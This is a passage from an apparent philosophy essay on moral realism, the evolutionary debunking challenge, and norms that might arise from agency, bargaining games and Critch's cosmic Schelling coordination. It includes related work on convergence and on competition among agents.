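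A god could play part of the witch's role. In *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, Morton considers the reply that God guided evolution so that we would have moral knowledge. This would help, because a God who knew the norms could shape our minds to fit them, like someone who read Rosie's envelope before programming her. But the usual reason for expecting God to do this is that a good God would want us to be good, and whether we know such moral claims is what is in dispute. Morton thinks believers can avoid this circularity by arguing that God had sufficient non-moral reasons to give us moral knowledge. They would still have to explain how God knows the norms, if the norms do not depend on God and cause nothing.

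Schechter is more willing to let realists rely on moral claims here. The critic says that the realist's beliefs do not fit together, so the realist may use any of those beliefs to show that they do. That seems right, so Enoch can rely on moral claims without arguing in a circle. But a non-circular explanation can still leave too much to luck, and Schechter is not satisfied with any of the third-factor explanations offered so far.

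### Doubting everything at once

Schafer asks why we should stop trusting our moral judgement but not our other judgements. He discusses Dustin Locke's example of Jack, whom Martians have brainwashed into believing that certain streaks come from protons. The Martians knew no physics and just liked the word "proton". When Jack learns this, he should doubt his belief, because he knows a good deal about how people form reliable beliefs about particles, and this kind of brainwashing is not one of the ways.

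Without moral assumptions, we have no comparable knowledge about moral judgement. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no standard by which to call our moral judgement unreliable. If we keep them, evolution appears to have served us fairly well, since it led us to care for children and return favours. Selim Berker makes a related point about our other abilities, such as perception. Nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on it, so it seems unfair to demand independent proof of reliability only from moral judgement.

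Carlsmith replies that our trust in eyesight is much better supported. Once we provisionally trust our eyes, we can find out how they focus light, and why animals that could see cliffs survived more often than those that could not. This account of how we got our eyes supports our trust in them, whereas Rosie's account of how she got her intuitions doesn't support her trust in those, and she can only repeat that they are correct.

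Berker doubts that such self-support is worth anything. He imagines a history book of unknown origin that includes a story about how careful readers destroyed all the inaccurate history books. The story gives us no reason to trust the book. Carlsmith finds this case difficult, but he adds a second book, in which we read that a king's monkey produced it by jumping on the king's pens, and that it is nevertheless completely accurate. If we knew that exactly one of the books was accurate, we would bet on the first. The non-naturalist's account of our moral opinions resembles the second book's account of itself.

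This is a good reason to treat moral judgement differently from eyesight, but Schafer's point also has some force against the story of Rosie. We know roughly how envelopes work, so we agree that Rosie's could contain any of a huge number of rules. We have no similar idea of what the basic norms might have been. A realist may insist that agony was never as likely to be good as bad, and that she need not give both possibilities equal weight before consulting her intuitions. Carlsmith would say that the realist's confidence comes from those same intuitions, whose origin is in question. The realist can answer that people have to start from something, and I doubt that either could persuade the other.

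### Rational insight and mathematics

A realist could also argue that moral facts explain something. Nagel suggests that people sometimes overcome their prejudices under strong pressure because they perceive, often inaccurately, that certain reasons exist. He also criticises Mackie for assuming that reasons are real only if we need them to explain events. Both claims may be correct, but if we know about reasons by perceiving them, reasons help to explain at least our opinions about them.

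Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion about the golden rule, which people in many places accept although evolution does not obviously favour it. Perhaps they accept it because they can see that it is true. Carlsmith thinks this is the most promising form of non-naturalism, because it gives us something like an ability to perceive norms. It is also riskier, because historians and psychologists may find an ordinary explanation for the golden rule, such as that people who depend on one another gain by following it. And if insight into norms comes with intelligence, we would expect intelligent aliens to share it, even if they started out eating their babies. Carlsmith also considers an AI system trained to maximise helium, and suspects that no amount of reasoning would lead it to prefer happiness.

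Mathematics seems to show that we can know about things that cause nothing. Numbers do not affect us, but we know that there is no largest prime. Justin Clarke-Doane, who examines the comparison in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), has argued that critics can reasonably demand only that our beliefs about such subjects be safe and sensitive. Beliefs are safe if we could not easily have been wrong, and sensitive if we would not have held them had they been false. If basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, our true beliefs about them are automatically sensitive, because those beliefs could not have been false. A scientific explanation of why we were bound to hold them would then show that they are safe.

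The example of pi makes me doubt that this is enough. Suppose the billionth digit is 9, and Merkel could not have associated apple pie with any other number. Rosie's feeling that the digit is 9 then passes both tests, but once she knows where the feeling came from, she has no reason to trust it.

Someone who sees one wolf go behind a rock, and then another, should expect two wolves or risk being eaten. Clarke-Doane has pointed out that we can describe this danger without mentioning numbers: there is a wolf behind the rock, a different wolf behind the rock, and no others. Those facts about wolves are enough to explain why people who miscounted were less likely to survive. The usefulness of counting therefore does not show that evolution made us good at arithmetic because arithmetic is true, or that our ancestors were in touch with numbers.

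Some philosophers explain mathematical knowledge another way, by holding that every consistent mathematical theory is true of something. Euclid's geometry and its rivals, for instance, each describe a different kind of space. On this view, mathematicians need no special luck to be right, because any consistent theory they came up with would have been correct about its own subject. Schechter describes the same idea applied to ethics, where every coherent practice of calling acts "right" would have a property that fitted it. The villagers who share water by household would then be correct about one kind of rightness, and those who share it by head would be correct about another. Neither side could be badly wrong, whereas moral realists think people can be. The village would also still have to decide how to share the water.

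So a critic whose only objection is that moral facts cause nothing would also have to doubt mathematics. But the comparison with mathematics doesn't explain how we know about either subject, and Schechter thinks realists about mathematics and logic face the same challenge. Moral realists also have fewer ways to meet it. Mathematicians who begin with different hunches can check one another's proofs line by line, and we would expect intelligent aliens to agree with the results.

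### Which realists have the problem

The argument does not apply to anti-realists who base norms on our attitudes, because on their view those attitudes help to explain the moral facts. Sharon Street's own constructivism is one such view.

Naturalist realists also avoid this problem, because they hold that moral facts have effects. If unfairness just is some people going thirsty while others have water to spare, the villagers can see it, and they can discover that they were wrong about it. Railton's account of how neglected interests lead to protest is one attempt to explain how people come to recognize such facts.

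However, Street thinks naturalists have only postponed the difficulty. Suppose people in another village use "fair" for whatever keeps the strongest families loyal. Both villages can observe who is thirsty and who is loyal, so they may agree about every natural fact but disagree about which of those facts constitutes fairness. A naturalist could say that each village's attitudes fix what its word refers to. But then the villages are talking about different things, and Street counts the view as anti-realist. She says the same of Railton's account of what is good for a person. If the naturalist instead says that one village has identified fairness correctly, regardless of anyone's attitudes, people would have to rely on their evaluative judgements to know which village that is, and Street's question about where those judgements came from would return.

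Naturalists can reply that we identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O because this best explains how water behaves and how we use the word, and that we can identify fairness with a natural property in the same way. That would be a reasonable answer for the villagers whose complaints about unfairness mostly follow thirst, but it would not help much with the other village, where they follow something else.

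Naturalism may also leave norms with less authority. A landowner might admit that his rule leaves people thirsty, admit that this is what unfairness is, and ask why he should care. A non-naturalist can answer that he has a reason to care, whatever he wants. Railton has to allow that the landowner may have no such reason. Many non-naturalists accept the difficulty of explaining moral knowledge because they think no description of thirst, however complete, amounts to a claim about what anyone ought to do.

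But it isn't obvious that further facts would have more authority. Carlsmith imagines a non-naturalist who sees someone being tortured and cares only about non-natural badness. She has to know that the torture has this extra property before it matters to her, just as Rosie has to know that the envelope favours helium. Nagel would reject this picture. He says the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious extra property. This makes the view sound less strange, but Nagel also holds that such claims are true independently of our beliefs, so we can still ask why our beliefs should match them.

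### Unknown or non-existent

The argument so far does not rule out objective norms of the kind non-naturalists describe, just as Rosie's envelope exists even though she can't read it. Someone who accepts the argument can remain a realist and admit that we do not know what the norms are. More often, critics are surer that torture is wrong than that any theory of its wrongness is correct, so they continue to hold that we have moral knowledge and conclude that moral facts depend on us.

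Carlsmith uses a second robot, Robby, to argue for the stronger conclusion that the norms probably do not exist. Robby's envelope is in a parallel world that nobody can visit. He believes in it only because Ed asked Merkel which kinds of robot reminded her of strawberry jam, and built him accordingly. Robby has no evidence that his envelope exists, whereas Rosie has Ed's word that he has seen hers.

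However, Robby's lack of evidence for the envelope does not by itself count against it. If the envelope affects nothing in his world, he would find no trace of it whether it existed or not. The same is true of norms that cause nothing. A critic who argues that there are no such norms has to add that we should not believe in things without a positive reason. Schechter accepts this principle and concludes that non-naturalist realism should not be our default view. But he thinks any good reason to believe it would be enough, and mentions Enoch's argument that we cannot make sense of deliberating about what to do unless there are truths for us to find. Carlsmith would reply that Robby also cannot make sense of his life without the envelope, and that this does not mean there is an envelope in the parallel world.

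### Small agents and large norms

Emmy, the embedded agent described earlier, is smaller than her world and has to reason about herself. These limitations don't prevent her from knowing a norm, but they both affect what she can do with it.

A norm can be short even if the world is large, such as "Nobody should go thirsty while others have water to spare." Emmy's size is more of a problem when she tries to apply it, because whether a rule for the well will leave anyone thirsty in fifty years depends on more rain, births and quarrels than she can model. The correct norm may also be too complicated for her, or she may never have thought of it. Her hypotheses about physics may leave out the truth as well, but there she can learn from a failed prediction that something is missing, whereas a norm that caused nothing would leave her no such evidence.

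Self-reference limits how far an agent can check her own reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. An agent who reasoned entirely within such a system would have to trust it without that proof. This limit applies equally when she designs a bridge and when she judges a rule for sharing water, so it gives her no special reason to doubt her moral judgement.

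More computing power would not solve Rosie's problem either. Even if she could predict the movement of every atom in her simulation for the next hundred years, she would not know what Ed was going to read out at the end.

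## Norms that agents could derive from agency and coordination

Rosie cannot learn what is in the envelope because nothing connects her to it. Some philosophers and game theorists look for norms that an agent could derive without such a connection. They start from facts any agent already has to deal with, such as that she acts and that other agents want some of the same things she does.

### Norms from what it is to act

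Constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Houses give a simple model. A house is for sheltering people, so one with holes in the roof is a bad house, and we need no further fact about value to say so. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that action also has standards of its own. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly like this:

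1. We can step back from our desires and ask whether to act on them, so we need reasons.
2. We find reasons in how we think of ourselves, for example as a mother or a good neighbour.
3. These roles matter to us only because we are beings who need reasons, so anyone who values anything must value this humanity in herself.
4. Reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so she must value humanity in other people too.

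The last step is the hardest to accept. The ideally coherent Caligula can value his own humanity and fully understand that his victims have reasons to want him to stop. It isn't clear what mistake he makes if he doesn't treat their reasons as his own.

Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises a problem that would remain even if all four steps worked. If Korsgaard tells someone that agents must value humanity, he can ask why he should care about being an agent. He may be happy to be a "shmagent", who does things that look just like actions but lack whatever aim makes them actions. Similarly, chess players have to aim at checkmate, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess.

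Constitutivists reply that we can refuse to play chess but cannot refuse to be agents, because refusing is also an action. Enoch answers that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give us a reason to care about its aim. A man who couldn't help playing chess might still have no reason to care whether he won. This seems right, but Korsgaard can still say that if we really cannot avoid a standard, we will go on using it whether or not we can justify it to someone outside it.

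### Two people and a load of firewood

Game theorists usually assume less about what action is and more about what agents want. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a simple bargaining game to ask why people so often divide things equally. Suppose two villagers find a load of firewood. Each demands a third, a half or two thirds without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to more than the load, they quarrel and neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they demanded. The table shows the share a villager receives.

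| Her demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that many villagers play this game in random pairs and copy the demands that bring in more wood. Those demands then become more common without anyone having to think about fairness.

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands a third gets a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing. Neither does as well as the others, so nobody copies them and equal division is stable.

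But so is a village in which half the people always demand a third and the other half always demand two thirds. The modest villagers get a third every time. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest partner, which happens half the time, and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half gets it from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, averaging a quarter, so the fairest person in the village does worst. The mix also corrects itself, because if greedy people become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less.

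This village wastes a third of its wood, since people average a third each instead of a half. Everyone would gain on average if they all switched to demanding half, but a person who switches alone loses. If the rest of the village is evenly divided between modest and greedy people, demanding half gets a person the most wood only once more than a third of the village does it.

A village's starting mix of demands determines which of the two outcomes it reaches. Skyrms simulated a version with ten slices of cake 10,000 times, starting each run with random proportions of people making each demand. In about 62 per cent of runs, everyone ended up demanding five slices. Most of the others ended with some people demanding four and the rest six, and a few ended in more unequal mixes.

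Equal division does better when people tend to meet others like themselves. In the firewood game, suppose that a fraction *e* of each person's meetings are with someone who makes the same demand, and that the rest are random. The mixed village settles where half of a greedy person's meetings are with modest people, so that greedy people average a third. Because greedy people now meet each other more often, this requires modest people to make up more than half the village. A newcomer who demands half also meets modest people half the time, and she meets others who demand half a fraction *e* of the time. She therefore averages 1/4 + *e*/2, which is more than a third if *e* is greater than 1/6, so people who demand half can then spread from small numbers. J. McKenzie Alexander and Skyrms found in 1999 that when simulated people bargained only with their neighbours and copied the most successful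 of them, nearly every population came to divide equally.

### Unfair shares between groups

Skyrms's villagers cannot tell one another apart. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor, one of the critics of Kitcher's history of ethics, models people who belong to visible groups and can make different demands of their own group and the other.

Suppose half the villagers wear red hats and half wear blue ones, and when a red meets a blue, the red demands two thirds and the blue one third. A red who demanded less would get less, and a blue who demanded more would get nothing. Nobody can do better by changing alone. Unlike the village of modest and greedy people, this one wastes no wood, because everyone knows who will give way.

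O'Connor found that unequal conventions of this kind arise easily even when the hats mark no other difference, and the two groups have the same abilities, want the same things and start with no prejudice against each other. She thinks this helps explain why differences such as gender and race so often determine who gets more. In many of her simulations, a minority was also more likely to end up with the smaller share. Members of a small group meet the large group often, so they quickly learn to make safe demands, and the large group then learns that it can ask for more. A group that would fare better than the other if bargaining failed also tends to gain an advantage.

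Unlike real people, O'Connor's reds and blues cannot argue, protest or form alliances. But these models show that rational agents who adapt to one another may settle on unfair terms, and that each agent may then have good reason to keep to them.

### Critch's question for every civilisation

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, looks for norms in a different kind of game. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. If you had agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow without saying where or when, and the phones were down, you would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because you would expect the other person to expect you there. If ten strangers were trying to join you, you could be more confident, because you would be guessing what most of a group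 would do rather than what one odd individual might. That would make you more willing to go, and the others would become more willing too, because they could work out that you would be.

Critch applies the idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. Take a population *P* and a question *Q*. The Schelling version of the question is

S(*P*, *Q*) is the question of what the most common answer in *P* regarding *Q* would be if each member answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that all were trying to give the most common answer.

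This is a different question from *Q*. If *Q* is whether it is good or bad to queue on the left of the well, the villagers can easily agree on one answer, and people in the next village may just as easily agree on the opposite. Even the choice of the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place depends on the population. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

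To avoid depending on local custom, Critch takes *P* to be all plausible intelligent civilisations, and he calls the answer they would reach the cosmic Schelling answer. These civilisations share no landmarks, so they can rely only on reasoning that nearly any of them could follow. He takes "stealing is bad" to mean only that stealing counts against a plan, so a plan that involves stealing might still be justified.

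Stealing is his main example. He defines it as taking resources across the boundary of an agent that is capable of coordination, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He then argues as follows:

1. Anything that makes plans and keeps resources needs some stability in order to function. Stealing disturbs it, so most civilisations, weighted by population, would develop some norm against stealing.
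2. It is hard to describe a successful civilisation whose accepted norm is that stealing is good. Its members would have to spend enormous effort guarding everything from everyone.
3. The first argument is short and general, while arguments on the other side have to be long or contrived. Intelligent beings would notice this difference.
4. Beings who were trying to give the same answer would expect one another to notice it, and would settle on the answer with the simple argument.
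5. So "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

The norm against stealing also applies at every scale, from individuals to villages, countries and civilisations. Critch thinks norms like this help larger and larger groups survive, which gives them more weight in the population he is asking about.

He admits that a simple argument can mislead. Suppose that 10 per cent of the population calls something good for an obvious reason, 20 per cent calls it bad for an obvious reason, and 70 per cent calls it good for a reason too difficult for us to understand. We might wrongly guess "bad" because we would see only the obvious reasons.

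### Recognising a norm without following it

Critch distinguishes three attitudes to a norm. Recognising it means seeing that it would be the common answer, endorsing it means telling others that it is good, and adhering to it means making some effort to live by it. He has known communities where everyone would have said that the most common answer about sex before marriage was "bad", although most people there were having it. A civilisation of pirates could likewise recognise that stealing is the wrong answer in the cosmic game and carry on stealing.

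This makes the claim easier to defend, because it can be true no matter how many people steal. It also means that less follows from the claim. Evidence that people everywhere condemn stealing, such as Curry and colleagues' study of 60 societies, is at best indirect support for a claim about what every kind of being would say in a hypothetical game.

A commenter on the essay objected that the question about stealing combines two questions, one about stealing from your own group and one about stealing from outsiders, and that the natural answers may be "bad" and "good" respectively. Bedouin raiders thought much the same about stealing cattle. Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, so stealing from outsiders is stealing at the next scale up and can ruin the larger system in the same way. He conceded that if beings had to say which kind of theft was *better*, they might well choose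 theft from outsiders.

The reply works only if there is a larger system worth preserving, such as the one between two villages that trade every week. A village that meets strangers once in a generation loses little by robbing them, and its members could give a short and general argument for doing so. To rule this argument out, Critch has to give extra weight to civilisations that have learned to cooperate on ever larger scales, and how much weight they deserve depends on which beings there are. He suggests asking the members of an imagined population which population *they* would consider fully general, averaging their answers, and repeating the process. He suspects that "stealing is bad" would still hold after this, but calls that speculation.

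Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that every civilisation would have much use for the idea of stealing. When he writes software with the help of AI agents, he often shuts one down and gives its resources to another. A civilisation of countless agents all serving one central intelligence might do this constantly. Its members might call it good, because waiting for permission wastes time, or they might never consider the question. Humans care about stealing because they have different aims and cannot simply make new people who share theirs.

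Critch replied that he had started from an attempt to describe mathematically the boundary between an agent and its environment, not from human worries about property. He noticed that agents who last tend to live among others who respect such boundaries, and only then found that "stealing" was the ordinary word for one way of violating them. He also pointed out that it is odd to count something as a separate agent if someone redirects it after nearly every step. For the thought experiment, he assumes that everybody is trying to answer the same question, but he doesn't claim that real civilisations are trying to do this.

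These replies clarify Critch's meaning but don't fully meet the objection. Dai's civilisation could work out the right answer if asked, much as we could work out the rules of a game we never play, but it would have learned very little about how to live. Much of the agreement also comes from the definition, since few beings would praise something described as upsetting other agents' plans without permission. Critch accepts that the first steps of his argument are close to obvious and thinks they have to be, because beings who cannot talk to one another can only agree on what is obvious.

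### What the firewood game leaves open

The bargaining model doesn't refute what Critch says about stealing, though it looks like a counterexample because its agents adapt to one another and settle on an unfair result. In every stable version of the game, people have settled expectations about who gets what, and all the villages would suffer if some of their members ignored the bargain and took the wood at night.

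But that includes the village of red and blue hats. A blue villager who insists on half the wood, rather than a third, upsets a stable expectation about who controls the extra sixth. If a norm against stealing protects whatever division people have come to expect, it protects the reds' two thirds. Critch leaves stable predation and parasitism out of his definition of stealing, so he cannot easily say that the reds are the thieves. He could ask separately whether it is good or bad for one group always to take more. The beings in his thought experiment share no marker like hat color, so they would probably find equal shares the obvious answer. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 in the same way as a partner they could not talk to, most chose fifty-fifty.

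Equal division is therefore a plausible cosmic Schelling answer, because it is symmetrical and easy to think of, as noon is. Critch's argument about stealing also relies on the claim that civilisations without the norm do badly. A village of modest and greedy people does do badly, and might lose out to one that shares equally. But the village of hats wastes nothing, so in the model it would grow just as fast as the equal sharers. If such villages are common, beings may recognise that equal shares would be the popular answer without needing to adopt the norm to prosper.

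### Convergence or a bargain

Some writers expect more than agreement on a few simple norms. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on a companion post about "moral ~realism", where the tilde means "approximately". The companion post proposes the convergent morality thesis, which holds that a fair share of all possible minds would want approximately the same things if they reflected for long enough, and that we would also end up considering those things good. The thesis is a prediction about minds, and an anti-realist can accept it.

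The author thinks it about 75 per cent likely, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, but says the figure is not robust. The main evidence is that people's views seem to converge when they reflect. We tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a subject longer than we have, and we can often find arguments that would have persuaded our earlier selves. The effect seems stronger for morality than for taste in art, though weaker between distant cultures than between similar ones.

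Minds with very different goals could still agree about some norms. A society that wanted only to make paperclips and another that wanted only staples might both forbid stealing, because each could then make more of what it wanted. Human morality may have begun in a similar way, as a means to having more descendants, but the author thinks that reflection has since taken us beyond that aim. In that case there are three possibilities, with these rough probabilities:

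- 40 per cent: each human would end up with significantly different values.
- 15 per cent: many humans would end up with the same values, but we couldn't expect other kinds of mind to share them.
- 45 per cent: our values would converge on something more universal, which some alien minds would share.

The second gets the lowest figure because it requires something special about the human species, whereas the other two apply one pattern to minds in general. That is some reason for a lower figure, but humans do share a kind of body, a long childhood and a recent ancestry, so it would not be surprising if people who reflect agreed with one another more than with intelligent octopuses. A commenter also suggested that much of the agreement among humans could be conformity. If so, we could infer nothing from it about societies we have never met, which is Galton's problem again.

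Only the last of the three possibilities directly supports the thesis, and 45 per cent is well short of 75. Much of the difference presumably comes from acausal trade, another route to agreement that the post describes. Agents who cannot communicate might still reason about what each would accept from the others, and all act on the bargain they would have made. The author does not claim to understand acausal trade well, but considers it a realistic way for many minds to arrive at a shared aim.

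One commenter objected that such a bargain isn't convergence, because people whose values had converged would have nothing to trade. The author answered that agents who knew about the bargain might let it influence their own reflection, and wasn't sure there was a clear line between bargaining and convergence.

We can usually tell whether people act alike because they have made a trade or because they share values, though some cases are unclear. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, an institute that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, gives an example in which trade alone is enough. Each person can spend her resources on something that she alone values or on something that everyone values a little. Acting separately, people choose the first and get a benefit of 1 each. If they all agree to pay for the shared good instead, each gets 1,000. Everyone would then be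 working for the same cause, but each would stop contributing if she could do so without losing the others' contributions. Someone who had come to care most about the shared good would keep contributing even then.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a kind of convergence in which people want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and would change what they do if they learned they had been wrong about it. No bargain could produce this kind of convergence. Forethought examines two arguments for expecting it, one from how much people agree now and one from past moral progress, and rejects both.

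### Disagreement as the normal case

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to search for a single morality on which everyone will converge. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, is about how to build AI systems that people with different moral views can live with. They criticise the Axiom of Rational Convergence as optional and doubtful. This axiom is the assumption that rational agents would settle on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues treat lasting disagreement as normal, and would have communities set different rules for different settings, adjust them as conditions change, and leave decisions to many overlapping authorities. They compare society to a quilt that people keep sewing and mending without expecting the patches to become one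 colour.

The surveys of the last forty years fit this picture better than they fit the convergent morality thesis. But most respondents had not reflected for long, so their answers are weak evidence of what ideal reflection would lead to. Leibo and colleagues don't need to settle whether it would lead to agreement. Even if agreement would come after ten thousand years, the villagers have to decide how to share the water this summer, and rules for living with disagreement would help them whichever view is correct.

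But communities can keep different rules only if they also accept some common ones, such as not burning one another's houses to settle disputes. These are much like the norms that Critch expects all civilisations to recognise, and the makers of paperclips and staples would share them too. So Leibo and colleagues could accept a little convergence on how to deal with others while still doubting that anyone will converge on what makes a good life. The difficulty is keeping the common rules from becoming like the convention about hats, which also keeps the peace.

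### When competition rewards cooperation

Bargains and common rules last only if those who keep them do at least as well as those who don't. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge addresses the familiar worry that competition removes every value that doesn't help its holder win, until only the drive to acquire more remains. He doubts that it usually works this way. He is discussing a future in which trillions of AI systems compete, but most of his evidence comes from biology. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, so variety persists.

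Millidge thinks human kindness also came out of competition, because people who form a group can defeat people who fight alone. Affection holds the group together, and anger leads its members to punish anyone who cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist a member who is becoming too powerful. Norms such as "do not steal" work as rules of thumb. Stealing sometimes benefits the thief, but it is hard to work out exactly when, and people who don't steal avoid serious mistakes.

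He lists the conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by dealing with one another.
- Cheating is possible, but they can do something to prevent it.
- They remember how others behaved and meet them again.
- They can communicate reasonably well.
- They cannot calculate the best action in every case, and so need general rules.

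If the last condition failed, agents might still cooperate, but only because each had calculated that cooperating was in its current interest. Millidge doubts that we would call this having values. AI systems might also not meet some of the other conditions, for example by merging with one another where humans would have to trade.

A small calculation shows why equal power matters. Suppose an agent can gain 3 a year by trading with its neighbours, or rob them once for 10, after which nobody will trade with it again. If the chance that their dealings continue for another year is always *δ*, trading is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. This is more than 10 when *δ* is above 0.7, so an agent that expects a long future with its neighbours does better by leaving their property alone. But suppose the agent is strong enough to rob them every year. Robbery is then worth 10/(1 − *δ*), which is more than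 trade is worth for any *δ*, and a longer expected future makes robbery more profitable.

Millidge notes a wide gap between being stronger than any other agent and being stronger than all the others combined. An agent in this gap can rob any one neighbour, but it still has a reason to cooperate because the others could form a coalition against it. It loses this reason once it is stronger than all of them combined.

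### What such norms could say to the strong

Some facts about these norms are as objective as any in engineering. A newcomer who demands half the wood in the village of modest and greedy people will get a quarter on average, even if everyone there thinks she will do better. An agent can also discover this from inside the world, because she can see the effects of failed bargains. Carlsmith's argument about access therefore doesn't apply.

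However, the fact that an action brings a benefit is a reason to act only for someone who wants that benefit. "Demand half if the others do" is good advice only for a villager who needs wood. Norms of this kind depend on what agents want, so they are not objective in the sense that realists care about, even if they help nearly every agent get something it wants.

Critch makes a slightly different claim for his norms. The cosmic Schelling answer to a question is the same whoever you ask and whatever you want, but there would be no answer if there were no minds. He says this is arguably a limited form of moral realism. Critch doesn't equate being good with being the common answer. If he did, his view would be anti-realist on the stricter definition, since what is good would depend on what a population would say. He says that the gap between "is" and "ought" remains, and when a commenter said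 he would rather follow his own considered morality, Critch found this reasonable and asked only that the commenter give cosmic Schelling norms some weight.

The hardest case is an agent strong enough to ignore everybody else. David Hume described it in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined us living among rational creatures too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. In his view, justice exists because it is useful to people who need one another's restraint, and these creatures have nothing to offer in return.

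One of Critch's commenters thought the beings of the cosmos would judge it good rather than bad to exploit powerless beings without limit. Critch disagreed, though with less confidence than he has about stealing. Almost any being might become powerless one day, so it would want a norm that protected the powerless, and would expect others to want it too. The strong also cannot be sure that they are the strongest, because they may one day meet another civilisation, or may already be living in a world that somebody else built and is watching.

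This gives many strong agents a reason for mercy, but the strength of that reason depends on the odds. If an agent would gain *g* by exploiting the weak, and something stronger would find out and impose a loss of *L* with probability *p*, the agent does better to refrain only if *pL* is greater than *g*. An agent that has searched its part of the universe and found nobody stronger may put *p* very low. It can recognise that everyone would answer "exploiting the weak is bad" and still lose nothing by exploiting them.

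Most people would say that the weak have a claim even on an agent that defeats all its rivals. Korsgaard's theory would support this view if it succeeded, because it starts from the fact that the agent acts, and such an agent still acts. But the theory depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing the humanity of the weak, which Caligula did not take.
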